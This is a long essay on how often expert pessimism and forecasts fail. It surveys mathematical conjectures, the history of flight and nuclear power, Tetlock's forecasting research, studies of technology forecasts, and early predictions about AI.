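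Specialists err in both directions. In 2006, Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, expected someone to prove the Unique Games Conjecture by 2011, but nobody did. The conjecture concerns how well fast algorithms can approximate the answers to hard problems. *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026) records that in January 2026 he thought a proof would take another 10 to 20 years, and it took seven months. Bettors are no steadier. Mowshowitz quotes a report that the market price for a solution to P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 percent to over 50 percent within a week. He thought the old price was too low and the jump was an overreaction.

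### The lead times

| Problem | Posed | Working approach visible | Proof | Lead time | Expert opinion before the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^√2 is transcendental | 1900 | 1929 | 1930 | 1 year | Nobody present would live to see it (about 1920) |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | about 1637 | 1984–86 | 1994 | 8–10 years | Route known, but out of reach |
| Poincaré conjecture | 1904 | 1982 | 2002–03 | 20 years | Route known, but stalled |
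| Bounded gaps between primes | 1849, in a stronger form | 2005 | 2013 | 8 years | Route known, but experts had tried it and failed |
| Navier–Stokes | 2000, in its prize form | about 2023 | September 2026 | 3 years | Centuries away, then perhaps close by June 2026 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | October 2026 | November 2026 | 6 weeks | New mathematics or a new connection needed |

The average lead time is about seven years, but the individual cases vary too much for that figure to be a useful forecast. For judging an expert's statement, it helps more to ask how often a person visiting the field shortly before a proof would have found no working approach. For bounded gaps, the approach was visible for eight of the last ten years, so a visitor at a random moment in that decade would have found none 20 percent of the time. Averaging all six cases gives:

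| Period before the proof | Share of the period with no working approach visible |
|---|---|
| Last 2 years | 24% |
| Last 10 years | 48% |
| Last 30 years | 77% |

These shares are rough likelihood ratios for a true report that no working approach is visible. The exact ratios should be somewhat higher, because some problems that stay open have a visible working approach, as Fermat's Last Theorem did in 1988. Such a report is fairly strong evidence against a proof within two years and weak evidence against one within thirty.

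An expert's pessimism is much less informative than such a report. Experts were pessimistic in all six cases, including the four in which the right approach had been public for years. Someone who hears "I don't see how anyone will do this" should therefore ask whether the expert knows of no route, or knows of one but thinks nobody can finish it. The second answer was common in the last few years before success.

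Six cases are too few for precise figures. Leaving out Riemann alone lowers the two-year share from 24 percent to 10. All six problems are famous and have been solved, so the table leaves out routes that looked equally promising but are still unfinished. The two proofs from 2026 had two of the three shortest lead times. If AI is the reason, the older cases overstate how much warning people will get in mathematics from now on.

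The date when experts could first see an approach also depends on hindsight. Counting from Stepanov's 1969 technique would give Riemann a lead time of 57 years instead of six weeks, and counting from the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture would give Fermat nearly 40. Before a proof exists, nobody can be certain which approach to count from. Ketan Mulmuley's Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme begun around 2001, aimed to show that the permanent is much harder to compute than the determinant. The November proofs settled that question without using it, so anyone counting from 2001 would have been counting from the wrong approach.

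## Technologies that experts called impossible or remote

The best-known examples of expert pessimism come from engineering and physics. Lord Kelvin supposedly said that aeroplanes were impossible, and Ernest Rutherford called atomic power moonshine. Events soon proved both men wrong. These cases seem closer to AGI than mathematical conjectures do, because AGI is also something to build, but they are less reliable than the mathematical record because people copy them from lists of famous blunders without checking who said what.

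### Flight

Futility Closet's *Three Strikes* (2007) is a typical list of sayings attributed to Kelvin, the most eminent British physicist of his day. It dates "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible" to 1895. No authentic source for those words is known, and Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* gives none. *Three Strikes* also says Kelvin called X-rays a hoax in 1883, twelve years before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them. It dates "Radio has no future" to 1897, but The Spectator (1902) reported that Kelvin expected wireless telegraphy across the oceans to succeed shortly. He could have changed his mind in those five years, but the earlier remark is unreliable without a source.

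Kelvin did write something similar about flight. In December 1896, he declined to join the Aeronautical Society, writing that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning" and expected nothing from the trials he had heard of. He gave no calculation and didn't say that flight was impossible. Orville Wright made the first controlled, powered flight seven years later, on 17 December 1903.

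In September 1901, Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers, wrote in *Is the Airship Coming?* that a machine able to carry one man "requires the discovery of some new metal or some new force". His main argument was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be built by a watchmaker and carry nothing heavier than an insect.

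The scaling law is correct, but it doesn't rule out a machine big enough to carry a person. Lift grows with wing area and with the square of speed. Doubling a machine's dimensions doubles the weight on each square foot of wing, so the machine must fly about 41 percent faster to stay up. It also needs more power for its weight, so there is a limit to its size, but Newcomb never calculated it.

Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that designers could avoid the scaling law by changing the model as they made it larger. In *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), Newcomb conceded that this was "quite true" but kept his conclusion. He also calculated that a wing ten feet square would carry a man at a few hundred feet a second, and asked how anyone could land at that speed. The Wrights avoided this problem by using about 500 square feet of wing and flying at an airspeed of roughly 50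 feet a second. They also used a petrol engine, whereas Newcomb had considered steam and electric power.

The sentence people most often hold against Newcomb is in the 1906 book. He wrote that "no possible combination of known substances", machinery and forces could produce "a practicable machine by which men shall fly long distances through the air", and that the demonstration of this was as complete as any in physics. By then, Wilbur Wright had flown 24 miles. But Newcomb says in his preface that he took the essay mainly from an October 1903 article in the *Independent*, so he may have written the sentence before anyone flew.

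Today in Science History quotes a more hopeful line from that article, that it was "quite likely" the twentieth century would see natural forces that could carry people between continents faster than a bird. In the book, which came out after the Wrights had succeeded, he weakened the wording to "not impossible".

How long it took to refute him depends on what counts as a long distance. The Wrights' longest flight of 1903 covered 852 feet. Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* then used the original sentence to show how wrong it had been.

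On 7 October 1903, a flying machine built by Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution fell into the Potomac as soon as it left its launcher. Two days later, the *New York Times* editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. On that basis, it estimated that mathematicians and mechanics might build a working flying machine in "one million to ten million years". Orville Wright flew 69 days after the editorial appeared, but the estimate was a joke at Langley's expense, so it is weak evidence of expert opinion. Another article of the time, *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, criticised the press coverage and praised Langley for his earnest attempt.

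Wilbur Wright's pessimism is better evidence, since few people alive knew more about flying. Speaking to the Aéro-Club de France in 1908, he recalled telling Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". The brothers flew in 1903. The only source for the remark is his own recollection seven years later, and he may have embellished it because their success had made it a good story.

*The Wright Brothers* quotes a lecture that Wilbur gave to engineers in Chicago around the same time, in September 1901. He said that people already knew how to build adequate wings and engines. Only balance and steering remained, and once someone had solved those, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". That same month, Newcomb was saying that a new metal was needed. Wilbur identified the missing piece correctly but, if he remembered the conversation accurately, overestimated the wait by a factor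 of about 25. Terence Tao's comments on the Riemann hypothesis had the same limitation.

Some people still didn't believe in flight after the Wright brothers had flown. Kelly (1955), in *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*, recounts that the brothers flew in 1904 and 1905 over a pasture beside a tram line, eight miles from Dayton, Ohio. Passengers who had seen them asked a Dayton newspaper why it printed nothing. Its city editor later admitted, "We just didn't believe it." Kelly partly blames scientists such as Newcomb, whose articles editors had read. Kelly was the Wrights' authorised biographer and had some reason to make the doubters look foolish. But the engineer Octave Chanute, who knew the brothers well, was already writing in March 1904 that they seemed to have produced a successful machine, according to Today in Science History.

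The editor is an extreme case of the uninformed outsider in the two-stage model, so the editor's statement that "nobody can fly" should hardly change a listener's view, whereas the same statement from Chanute would have been strong evidence.

### Nuclear energy

In 1932, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium nuclei with a beam of protons at Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge. One newspaper reported that the discovery might multiply the electrical power available to mankind 160 times, according to New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*. Rutherford responded to such hopes in a speech in Leicester on 11 September 1933.

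Reports of Rutherford's remarks differ on how much he ruled out. According to *The Times*, as reproduced by Today in Science History, he said that anyone expecting "a source of power from transformation of these atoms" was "talking moonshine". In a longer version from a Canadian newspaper, reprinted in the quotation collection *Ernest Rutherford*, he said more narrowly that "we cannot hope to obtain energy for practical use in this way", and that the knowledge might be of practical value some day, "but there is no indication of it yet". The journal *Nature* shortened his remarks to a warning that hopes of power from atomic transmutation were "the merest moonshine".

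The narrow claim, that a proton beam was not a practical way to get power from atoms, was correct. When a proton split a lithium nucleus, the fragments carried about 17 million electronvolts, many times the proton's own energy. But at half a million volts, only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus, and the beam returned less than a millionth of the energy put into it. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, compares getting power this way to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN.

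Rutherford left out neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in the same laboratory in 1932. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read the *Times* report and was annoyed by its certainty. By his own account, this helped prompt him to realise, while crossing a London street soon afterwards, that an element that absorbed one neutron and released two could sustain a chain reaction. Historians disagree about when he had the idea and how complete it was at first.

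Szilard had a method in mind, but he didn't know of any element that would work, and he spent years considering the wrong ones, including beryllium and indium. In December 1938, more than a year after Rutherford's death, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence that uranium splits.

Historians also disagree about what Rutherford believed. On one reading, he dismissed only the methods he had just described. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* adds that he understood the energy stored in the atom better than anyone, and feared that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace. The historian John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford may have seen the potential for a weapon and hidden it. If so, his "moonshine" remark wasn't an honest report of what he knew. But Rutherford remained sceptical about atomic power until he died, which fits the simpler explanation that he meant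 what he said.

Early in 1939, just after the discovery of fission, Enrico Fermi told Leo Szilard and Isidor Rabi that a chain reaction in uranium was a "remote possibility". Rabi asked what he meant, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

Within weeks, experiments in New York and Paris showed that fission releases neutrons. Fermi led the team that started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, nearly four years after his estimate and nine after Rutherford's speech. The outcome counts only mildly against Fermi, since he had allowed for success. Someone who had said 50 percent would have given it five times the probability he did.

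### Neutrinos and the composition of stars

Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930 to account for energy that seemed to vanish in some radioactive decays. In a letter to *Nature* in April 1934, Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls estimated that such a particle could travel through about 10^16 kilometres of solid material, or roughly a thousand light years, before interacting with it. They concluded that there was "no practically possible way of observing the neutrino".

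Clyde Cowan, Frederick Reines and their colleagues detected neutrinos in 1956, 22 years later. They put about 200 litres of water next to a reactor at Savannah River in South Carolina, where more than ten trillion neutrinos a second passed through each square centimetre. Bethe and Peierls had put the effective target area of a nucleus at no more than 10^-44 square centimetres. That water contains about 1.3 × 10^28 hydrogen nuclei, so at ten trillion neutrinos a second their limit gives:

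10^13 × 10^-44 × 1.3 × 10^28 ≈ 0.0013 events a second, or about five an hour

The experimenters recorded about three neutrino events an hour. A gram of radium, a strong source in 1934, would have produced about one event every 800 years in the same water from a metre away, assuming one neutrino per decay. So Bethe and Peierls's 1934 estimate was good, and their conclusion was right for every source available at the time. They couldn't have planned to use a nuclear reactor, because nobody had yet discovered fission.

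In 1835, the French philosopher Auguste Comte claimed that we could work out the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the heavenly bodies but would "never be able by any means to study their chemical composition", because we can only look at them. Gustav Kirchhoff disproved this for the Sun 24 years later, in 1859, when he explained the dark lines in its spectrum as the marks of particular elements. By 1864, William Huggins and William Miller had identified elements in other stars.

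He was nearly right that we can study stars only by looking at them, but he wrongly assumed that light carries no information about chemistry. Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of the Sun's dark lines by 1815, and in 1826 William Henry Fox Talbot suggested that a flame's spectrum could be used to identify what was burning. A well-informed person in 1835 could therefore have doubted the word "never", though nobody yet knew how to interpret the lines.

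| Speaker | Date | Claim | Time until success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comte | 1835 | Impossible to learn what stars are made of | 24 to 29 years |
| Kelvin | December 1896 | No faith in flight except by balloon | 7 years |
| Wilbur Wright | 1901, as he recalled in 1908 | Flight is 50 years away | 2 years |
| Newcomb | September 1901 | Carrying a man needs a new metal or force | 2 years |
| *New York Times* | October 1903 | One to ten million years, in jest | 69 days |
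| Rutherford | September 1933 | No useful power from splitting atoms in this way | 9 years, by another method |
| Bethe and Peierls | April 1934 | No practical way to observe the neutrino | 22 years |
| Fermi | Early 1939 | 10 percent chance of a chain reaction | Nearly 4 years |

### Three kinds of error

Kelvin's letter, the *Times* editorial and Wilbur's remark to his brother expressed a mood. They involved no calculation and had little reasoning behind them. Wilbur's case shows that even someone with excellent technical knowledge can predict a date this way.

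Others reasoned soundly about one method but overlooked another. Rutherford was right about proton beams, and Newcomb was right that scaling up a fixed design makes it worse. But they, or the people quoting them, were wrong to extend these results to every possible method. Newcomb had less excuse because Bell had told him about an alternative. He also compared flight with squaring the circle and trisecting the angle, which mathematicians had proved impossible with the permitted tools, though he had no proof about flight and had only listed difficulties with the designs he knew.

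A third group made a reasonable judgement that a later discovery overturned. Bethe and Peierls belong here, and so does Fermi, because nobody had yet measured whether fission releases neutrons. Kelvin belongs here too, for his estimate of the Sun's age. He assumed that the Sun shone by shrinking under its own gravity, which could keep it hot for only some tens of millions of years. In 1862, he explicitly made an exception for sources of heat "now unknown to us". The Sun is actually powered by nuclear fusion and is about 4.6 billion years old.

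Newcomb also allowed that flight might be possible with a material a hundred times as strong as steel or a way to reverse gravity. But the Wrights flew with wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine. An expert who says "not without a new discovery" can be wrong because the discovery arrives or because it wasn't needed.

Some cases can't be assigned to just one kind. Rutherford overlooked a route that Szilard found almost at once, but that route produced no results until physicists discovered fission. Asking Rutherford about neutrons in 1933 could have produced a better answer about what was possible in principle, but probably not about when it would happen.

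### Whether Fermi was wrong

Yudkowsky had earlier argued that Fermi's 10 percent estimate was too low because, with so many elements in the periodic table, surely one would sustain a chain reaction. In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* (Yudkowsky, 2013), he accepted that the estimate might have been justified. Every practical path to a nuclear weapon, including the one through plutonium, may have depended on uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. If so, nuclear weapons were nearly impossible on Earth, and a physicist had good reason to expect failure. Yudkowsky still couldn't see why the figure should be 10 percent rather than 2 or 50.

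A commenter disputed the argument from the periodic table on the grounds that either all fissions release neutrons or, probably, none do, so the elements don't have independent chances of working. If ten elements each had an independent 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one works would be about 65 percent, but if they all succeed or fail together, it stays at 10 percent. The same question arises whenever someone argues that one of many approaches to a problem is bound to work, because approaches that share an unproven assumption can all fail for the same reason.

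Another reader thought the claim that all paths depended on natural uranium-235 was too strong, since a civilisation could have spent another century or two on particle physics and trillions of dollars on making its starting material. Someone replied that Fermi was thinking about the coming war. They could both be right, because success can be unlikely within five years but likely within two hundred.

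Yudkowsky also asked for other cases where a scientist was wrongly pessimistic but had the better argument, given what people knew at the time. He excluded technologies that had taken more than about seventy years to arrive. He was wary of the exercise because anyone who tries hard enough can find an excuse for nearly any mistake.

The suggestions were hard to classify. Theory had implied that crystals one atom thick would be unstable, yet Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated graphene in 2004. One reader said that the theory was correct for crystals of practically infinite size. Another said that it was correct because loose sheets of graphene do roll up, and that the pessimists had merely forgotten that one could put the sheet on a backing. If so, their mistake resembles Newcomb's. One reader called Comte's claim a blunder, while another defended it because Anders Ångström didn't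 establish until the 1850s that elements absorb and emit light at characteristic wavelengths.

In the reply most relevant to forecasting, a reader defended most pessimists by arguing that nearly all supposed breakthroughs fail, often for reasons nobody anticipated, so an expert without strong evidence of success should expect failure. The reader suggested that doubters look through old journals and count the amazing advances that came to nothing. This argument supports giving a low probability, as Fermi did, but it doesn't justify Newcomb's near-certainty, because a high failure rate among inventions doesn't prove that any particular one will fail.

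### Judging from a list of failures

These cases show that a leading expert can be badly wrong a few years before success, even when that expert is the one about to succeed. Two years before he achieved flight, Wilbur Wright thought it was 50 years away. So a sincere "nobody knows how" from the best-placed person in a field doesn't rule out success within two or three years.

These examples can't show how often experts are wrong, because people remember such statements when they fail. If experts made a thousand of them and only 1 percent turned out to be wrong, there would still be ten good stories. To support Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, we would also need to count the statements that held up. The same selection affects the time until success. A technology that arrives two years after an expert dismissed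 it makes a better anecdote than one that takes sixty, so the short waits in famous examples don't suggest that success usually comes soon after such a statement.

Newcomb's writing also includes pessimistic judgments that have held up, which lists of blunders leave out. In the 1901 article, he recalled that Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by setting off explosives, and that enthusiasts had ridiculed the scientists who correctly called the attempt absurd. In the 1906 essay, he dismissed a proposal to make a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin, hollow shell, because no known material could withstand the pressure. Nobody has flown one in the 120 years since.

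## How often such statements fail when all of them are counted

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke wrote in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible, and very probably wrong when he calls something impossible. If this rule, now known as Clarke's first law, were true, such a scientist's statement that AGI is impossible would be a reason to expect AGI.

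Clarke's evidence was a collection of stories, including Newcomb's. Isaac Asimov later added the corollary that when the public enthusiastically backs an idea such scientists reject, the scientists are probably right. Such ideas come and go, and hardly anyone keeps a list of the scientists who correctly dismissed them.

### The missing denominator

The same list of 20 famous blunders fits very different failure rates:

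| Impossibility statements that experts made | Failures on the list | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 1% |

Even a failure rate of 50 percent wouldn't justify Clarke's "very probably wrong". Lists miss some failures because people forget obscure ones, but people forget statements that held up much more easily.

Statements without a deadline are also hard to count. One success refutes "it's impossible", but only a proof can confirm it, so a statement that no one has refuted in thirty years is like a conjecture that is still open. Suppose everything that experts called impossible had a 1 percent chance of being achieved each year, the same as the chance that one of Hisano and Sornette's open conjectures would be solved. Clarke's law would look false after ten years, when 10 percent of the statements had been refuted, and true after three hundred,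 when 95 percent had been.

A fair count therefore needs statements with deadlines, and somebody has to collect them without knowing how they turned out.

### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock made such a count for politics and economics. David Epstein reports in *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) that Tetlock questioned 284 experts, who averaged more than 12 years' experience, and gathered 82,361 probability estimates over 20 years. Collins's *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's 2005 book of the same name, explains that experts rated three possible outcomes for each question from 0 to 10, such as economic growth below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or above 3.25 percent. The 82,361 estimates therefore amount to about 27,500 forecasts.

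Epstein reports that 15 percent of the events experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and that more than a quarter of those they called sure things did not. A review of Tetlock's later book, *Superforecasting*, puts the second figure at about 27 percent and describes the first group as events with "little or no chance".

How bad the 15 percent looks depends on what "little or no chance" covers. On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10, an expert who thinks an event has a 4 percent chance has to round it to 0, so a few events rated 0 should happen even if the expert's judgement is perfect. If the phrase also covers ratings of 1, up to a tenth of the events should happen. The experts were overconfident either way, perhaps by as little as 5 percentage points or by nearly 15.

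These results contradict Clarke's law, at least for politics, because the experts were right about 85 percent of the events they ruled out. When they called an event impossible, that was also evidence against it. An outcome picked at random from three has a one-in-three chance, or odds of 1 to 2. Events the experts called impossible happened with odds of 15 to 85, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.35. This ratio overstates the experts' skill, since anyone could have seen that some of those outcomes were less likely than one in three. Collins reports that over all their forecasts, the experts barely did better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability.

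Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* notes that an unusually confident group of experts was more likely to call things certain or impossible. Tetlock called such people hedgehogs, because they apply one big idea to everything, and found that foxes, who combine many small ideas, forecast better. When events surprised them, foxes made about 59 percent of the change in belief that Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs made 19 percent. So the 15 percent probably comes disproportionately from people with poor records, and a cautious expert who rarely says "impossible" may deserve more trust.

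For a statement that a particular technology won't exist within five years, 15 percent is probably too high, mainly because one of Tetlock's three outcomes had to happen by the deadline, whereas a technology may not arrive. The economist Bryan Caplan also objected that Tetlock had deliberately asked hard questions, according to Shortform, a publisher of book guides. Easy questions would have lowered the failure rate, but this matters little for AGI, since its date is a hard question too.

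Accuracy over longer horizons is harder to judge. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, notes that the book's results come mostly from forecasts of one to five years. Tetlock has said there is no evidence that such experts can predict anything ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". This had led Muehlhauser to expect a larger decline in accuracy after five years than he found.

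### Forecasts that a technology will arrive

Studies of technology forecasts mostly cover the opposite kind of statement, that something will exist by a given year. Their results seem to conflict badly:

| Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 310 technology forecasts | 10 years or less | Event close to the predicted year | 38–39% |
| The same set | 11 years or more | Event close to the predicted year | 14% |
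| A 1967 list for the year 2000 | 33 years | Judged correct for 2000 | About 80% in computing and communications, under about 50% elsewhere |
| 81 military forecasts for 2020 | 20 to 30 years | Available by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| 18 forecasts about mental health care | 30 years | Happened, or didn't, as predicted | 72% |
| 31 forecasts about rehabilitation after brain injury | 30 years | Happened, or didn't, as predicted | About 80% |

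The first two rows come from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013). Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30 percent of the horizon in either direction, so a forecast from 1990 that something would happen in 2010 was correct if it happened between 2004 and 2016. If it happened in 2001, the forecast counted as a failure, just as if it had never happened. So a success rate of 14 percent doesn't mean that 86 percent of the technologies failed to appear. The study found that forecasters expected events too late as often as too early. It also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while methods based on numerical data were best at predicting when.

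New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a later study by the team that covered more forecasts. The analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and managed to check 1,055. Shorter-term forecasts again did better, and six of the eight forecasting methods beat a theoretical random guess. Muehlhauser doesn't find that comparison convincing, because it isn't clear what a random guess about an open-ended technological event would be.

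Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, used a much more lenient test. They gathered predictions from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score them. A technology counted if anyone in the world had qualified a prototype, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally, and there was no penalty for arriving early. Their test was stricter in two ways. They removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available", and they published two years before the deadline. The 76 percent and the 14 percent therefore mainly measure different things.

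Kott and Perconti's 38 forecasts about sensing, computing and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found a similar gap in the 1967 list and attributed it to steady trends in the cost and power of computers that forecasters could already see in 1967. Forecasters have no comparable trend to extend for an idea that nobody has had.

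Muehlhauser concluded that old long-range forecasts generally teach very little. Most gave no probabilities, which makes their success rate hard to judge, since being right half the time is excellent for someone who claimed 50 percent confidence but terrible for someone who claimed 90. Few had an obvious baseline for comparison, and forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate because nobody planned to check. He commissioned a new study from the team behind Fye et al. and found its results hard to learn from too.

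### Forecasts that a technology will not arrive

Explicit forecasts that something will not happen are scarce, and researchers rarely score them separately. One of Muehlhauser's examples is a 1983 forecast that large corporate farms with absentee owners would "not account for a significant number of farms" by 2000. Without a definition of "large" or "significant", nobody can say whether it failed.

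Kott and Perconti's 81 statements include five of this kind, all from a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon. He predicted that ground vehicles and aircraft would have neither laser weapons nor electromagnetic guns, that battlefield vehicles would not run on batteries, that tanks would be no lighter, and that networks could not distribute images on the battlefield. The prediction about images clearly failed, since soldiers were sharing drone video long before 2020. The one about electromagnetic guns held, since no army had fielded one by then. If only one of the five failed, the failure rate was 20 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 70 percent.

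The study of mental health care is a little better balanced. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, its panel predicted in 1981 that nine developments would occur and nine would not, and five of the 18 predictions were wrong. Between 0 and 56 percent of the "will not" forecasts failed, depending on how many of the five errors were among them.

*A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy* (Finley and Parente, 2019) reviews predictions that fifty professionals made in 1987 about 31 possible developments in their field. About 80 percent of the predictions were correct, so roughly six were wrong. Most of the errors were developments that the panel expected but that didn't happen, so the panel apparently erred less often by ruling out something that later occurred.

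All these studies can miss technologies that no one predicted. Kott and Perconti note that they did not count such cases. An expert who never considers a technology won't call it impossible, so even a complete record of claims of impossibility would understate how often experts are surprised.

### Goals that proved harder than expected

Stories of experts who were too optimistic are as easy to collect as Clarke's. *We're putting together a list of big, high profile goals*, by the statistician Andrew Gelman, expands a list Mark Palko began of problems that turned out much harder than people thought around 1970. Palko named cancer, fusion reactors, artificial intelligence and artificial hearts. Gelman added several intellectual projects, including game theory, whose practitioners in the 1950s wrote as though they had solved nearly all the important problems. According to one reader, Marvin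 Minsky, a founder of AI research, once assigned computer vision to a student as a summer project.

In Palko's view, a run of successes had misled people in each field into thinking that a long period of progress was just beginning or half over, when it was nearly finished. Engineers had gone from the atomic bomb to a reactor small enough for a submarine in only about a decade, so a fusion reactor seemed likely to follow the hydrogen bomb just as quickly.

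Homi Bhabha, the physicist who presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in 1955, predicted there that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules out of a fusion reaction after its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the fuel, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. No power station runs on fusion yet, so a sceptic who said in 1955 that fusion power was more than fifty years away would have been right.

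Fusion also shows that success can be far away even when there is an approach. Physicists have been trying to confine hot gas with magnets since the 1950s, so the lead time is already more than three times the 20 years between Hamilton's work on Ricci flow and Perelman's proof. If AGI needs anything like that much engineering after the missing ideas arrive, the two-stage model's average lead times of two and ten years are too short.

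RAND's first Delphi study, a 1964 exercise in which experts answered questions in several rounds and saw one another's replies, also produced forecasts that seem to have failed. *Delphi* (2016) lists general immunization, limited weather control and a crewed landing on Mars among the apparent misses. It also lists the forecast that world population would be below 6 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so that forecast was off by only about 2 percent, a much smaller error than the one about Mars.

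Such lists also don't give the total number of cases, and some of the failures on them later become successes. One of Gelman's readers suggested gene therapy, noting that sickle cell disease still had no cure although scientists had known its cause for over 60 years. The US Food and Drug Administration approved two gene therapies for the disease in December 2023. Another reader thought that for everything that had gone slower than people expected in 1970, something else, such as crop yields, had gone much faster.

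Whether a goal counts as missed can depend on how it is worded. In 1964, the National Institutes of Health set out to put an artificial heart into a human by the end of the decade. Palko counts this as a missed target, but that is true only if the goal meant a permanent replacement. In April 1969, the surgeon Denton Cooley kept a patient alive on an artificial heart for about 64 hours until a donor heart arrived.

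### Impossibility claims that held

In 1775, the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposed methods for doubling the cube, trisecting the angle or squaring the circle, or proposed perpetual motion machines. Nobody had yet proved any of these impossible. Wantzel showed in 1837 that the first two cannot be done with compass and unmarked ruler, and Ferdinand von Lindemann showed the same for the third in 1882. In the 1840s, physicists established the conservation of energy, which rules out most perpetual motion machines. All four of the Academy's judgements have held for 251 years.

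The light-speed limit has also survived a serious challenge. In September 2011, the OPERA team in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel slightly faster than light. Most physicists expected an error, and the team later traced the result mainly to a badly connected cable.

Even claims like these sometimes fail in practice, usually because people apply a sound result too widely. In 1873, Ernst Abbe showed that a light microscope can't separate details closer together than about half the wavelength of the light. His physics was correct, but the limit applied only to points that glow at the same time. From the 1990s, Stefan Hell and others got round it by switching fluorescent molecules on and off so that neighbouring ones glowed at different times.

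No comparable law or theorem rules out AGI, so an expert who calls it impossible can't cite the track record of the people who rejected perpetual motion as support.

### Failure rates a forecaster can defend

Nobody seems to have collected a large sample of statements that a technology won't arrive, without knowing the outcomes, and then counted how many failed. The ranges below combine the nearest available evidence with judgement:

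| Statement | Defensible failure rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible, because of a theorem or a well-tested law | Under 1%, if the result really covers the case | The Academy's judgements and similar cases |
| Not within 5 years, without a proof | 3–15% | Rates for conjectures at the low end, Tetlock's experts at the high end |
| Not within 10 years, without a proof | 6–20% | Rates for conjectures give 6 to 10%; the rest allows for overconfidence |
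| Not within 30 years, without a proof | 15–50% | Rates for conjectures give 16 to 26%; the 1981 panel allows up to 56% |
| Never, without a proof | Rises with time, perhaps past 50% after a century | Rates for conjectures |
| Certain to happen within 5 years | About 25% | Tetlock's experts |
| Will happen within 20 to 33 years | 20–50%, or higher outside computing | Kott and Perconti, Albright and the two health panels |

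The five-year range for "not within" statements is the best supported, but its upper end comes from politics and its lower end from mathematics. Tetlock's sample is also less informative than its size suggests, because when twenty experts call the same event impossible and it happens, that one event adds twenty failures to the count. At thirty years, there is too little evidence to tell whether such statements fail one time in six or one time in two.

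Using the table to judge new predictions also assumes that the future will resemble the past. If AI has helped people solve hard problems faster, as it has in mathematics, predictions of "not within ten years" will fail more often than they used to.

A claim only that no one knows how to solve a problem doesn't belong in the table, because it sets no deadline. The closest thing to a failure rate for such claims comes from the Erdős problems that DeepMind tried, most of which are obscure. At least 1.3 percent of them were wrongly labeled "open".

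## The record of expert forecasts about AI

AI researchers have been forecasting progress in their field since the 1950s, long enough that many of the dates they predicted have passed. Some forecasts were far too optimistic and others far too pessimistic.

### Early optimism and later pessimism

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, a well-known open problem in algebra, in 1996, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 39 years after the prediction. In 1965, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967, Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within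 a generation.

These men had programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles by searching through possible steps, and they expected the same approach to work for nearly everything else. As with fusion, having an approach was little help in predicting how long the work would take.

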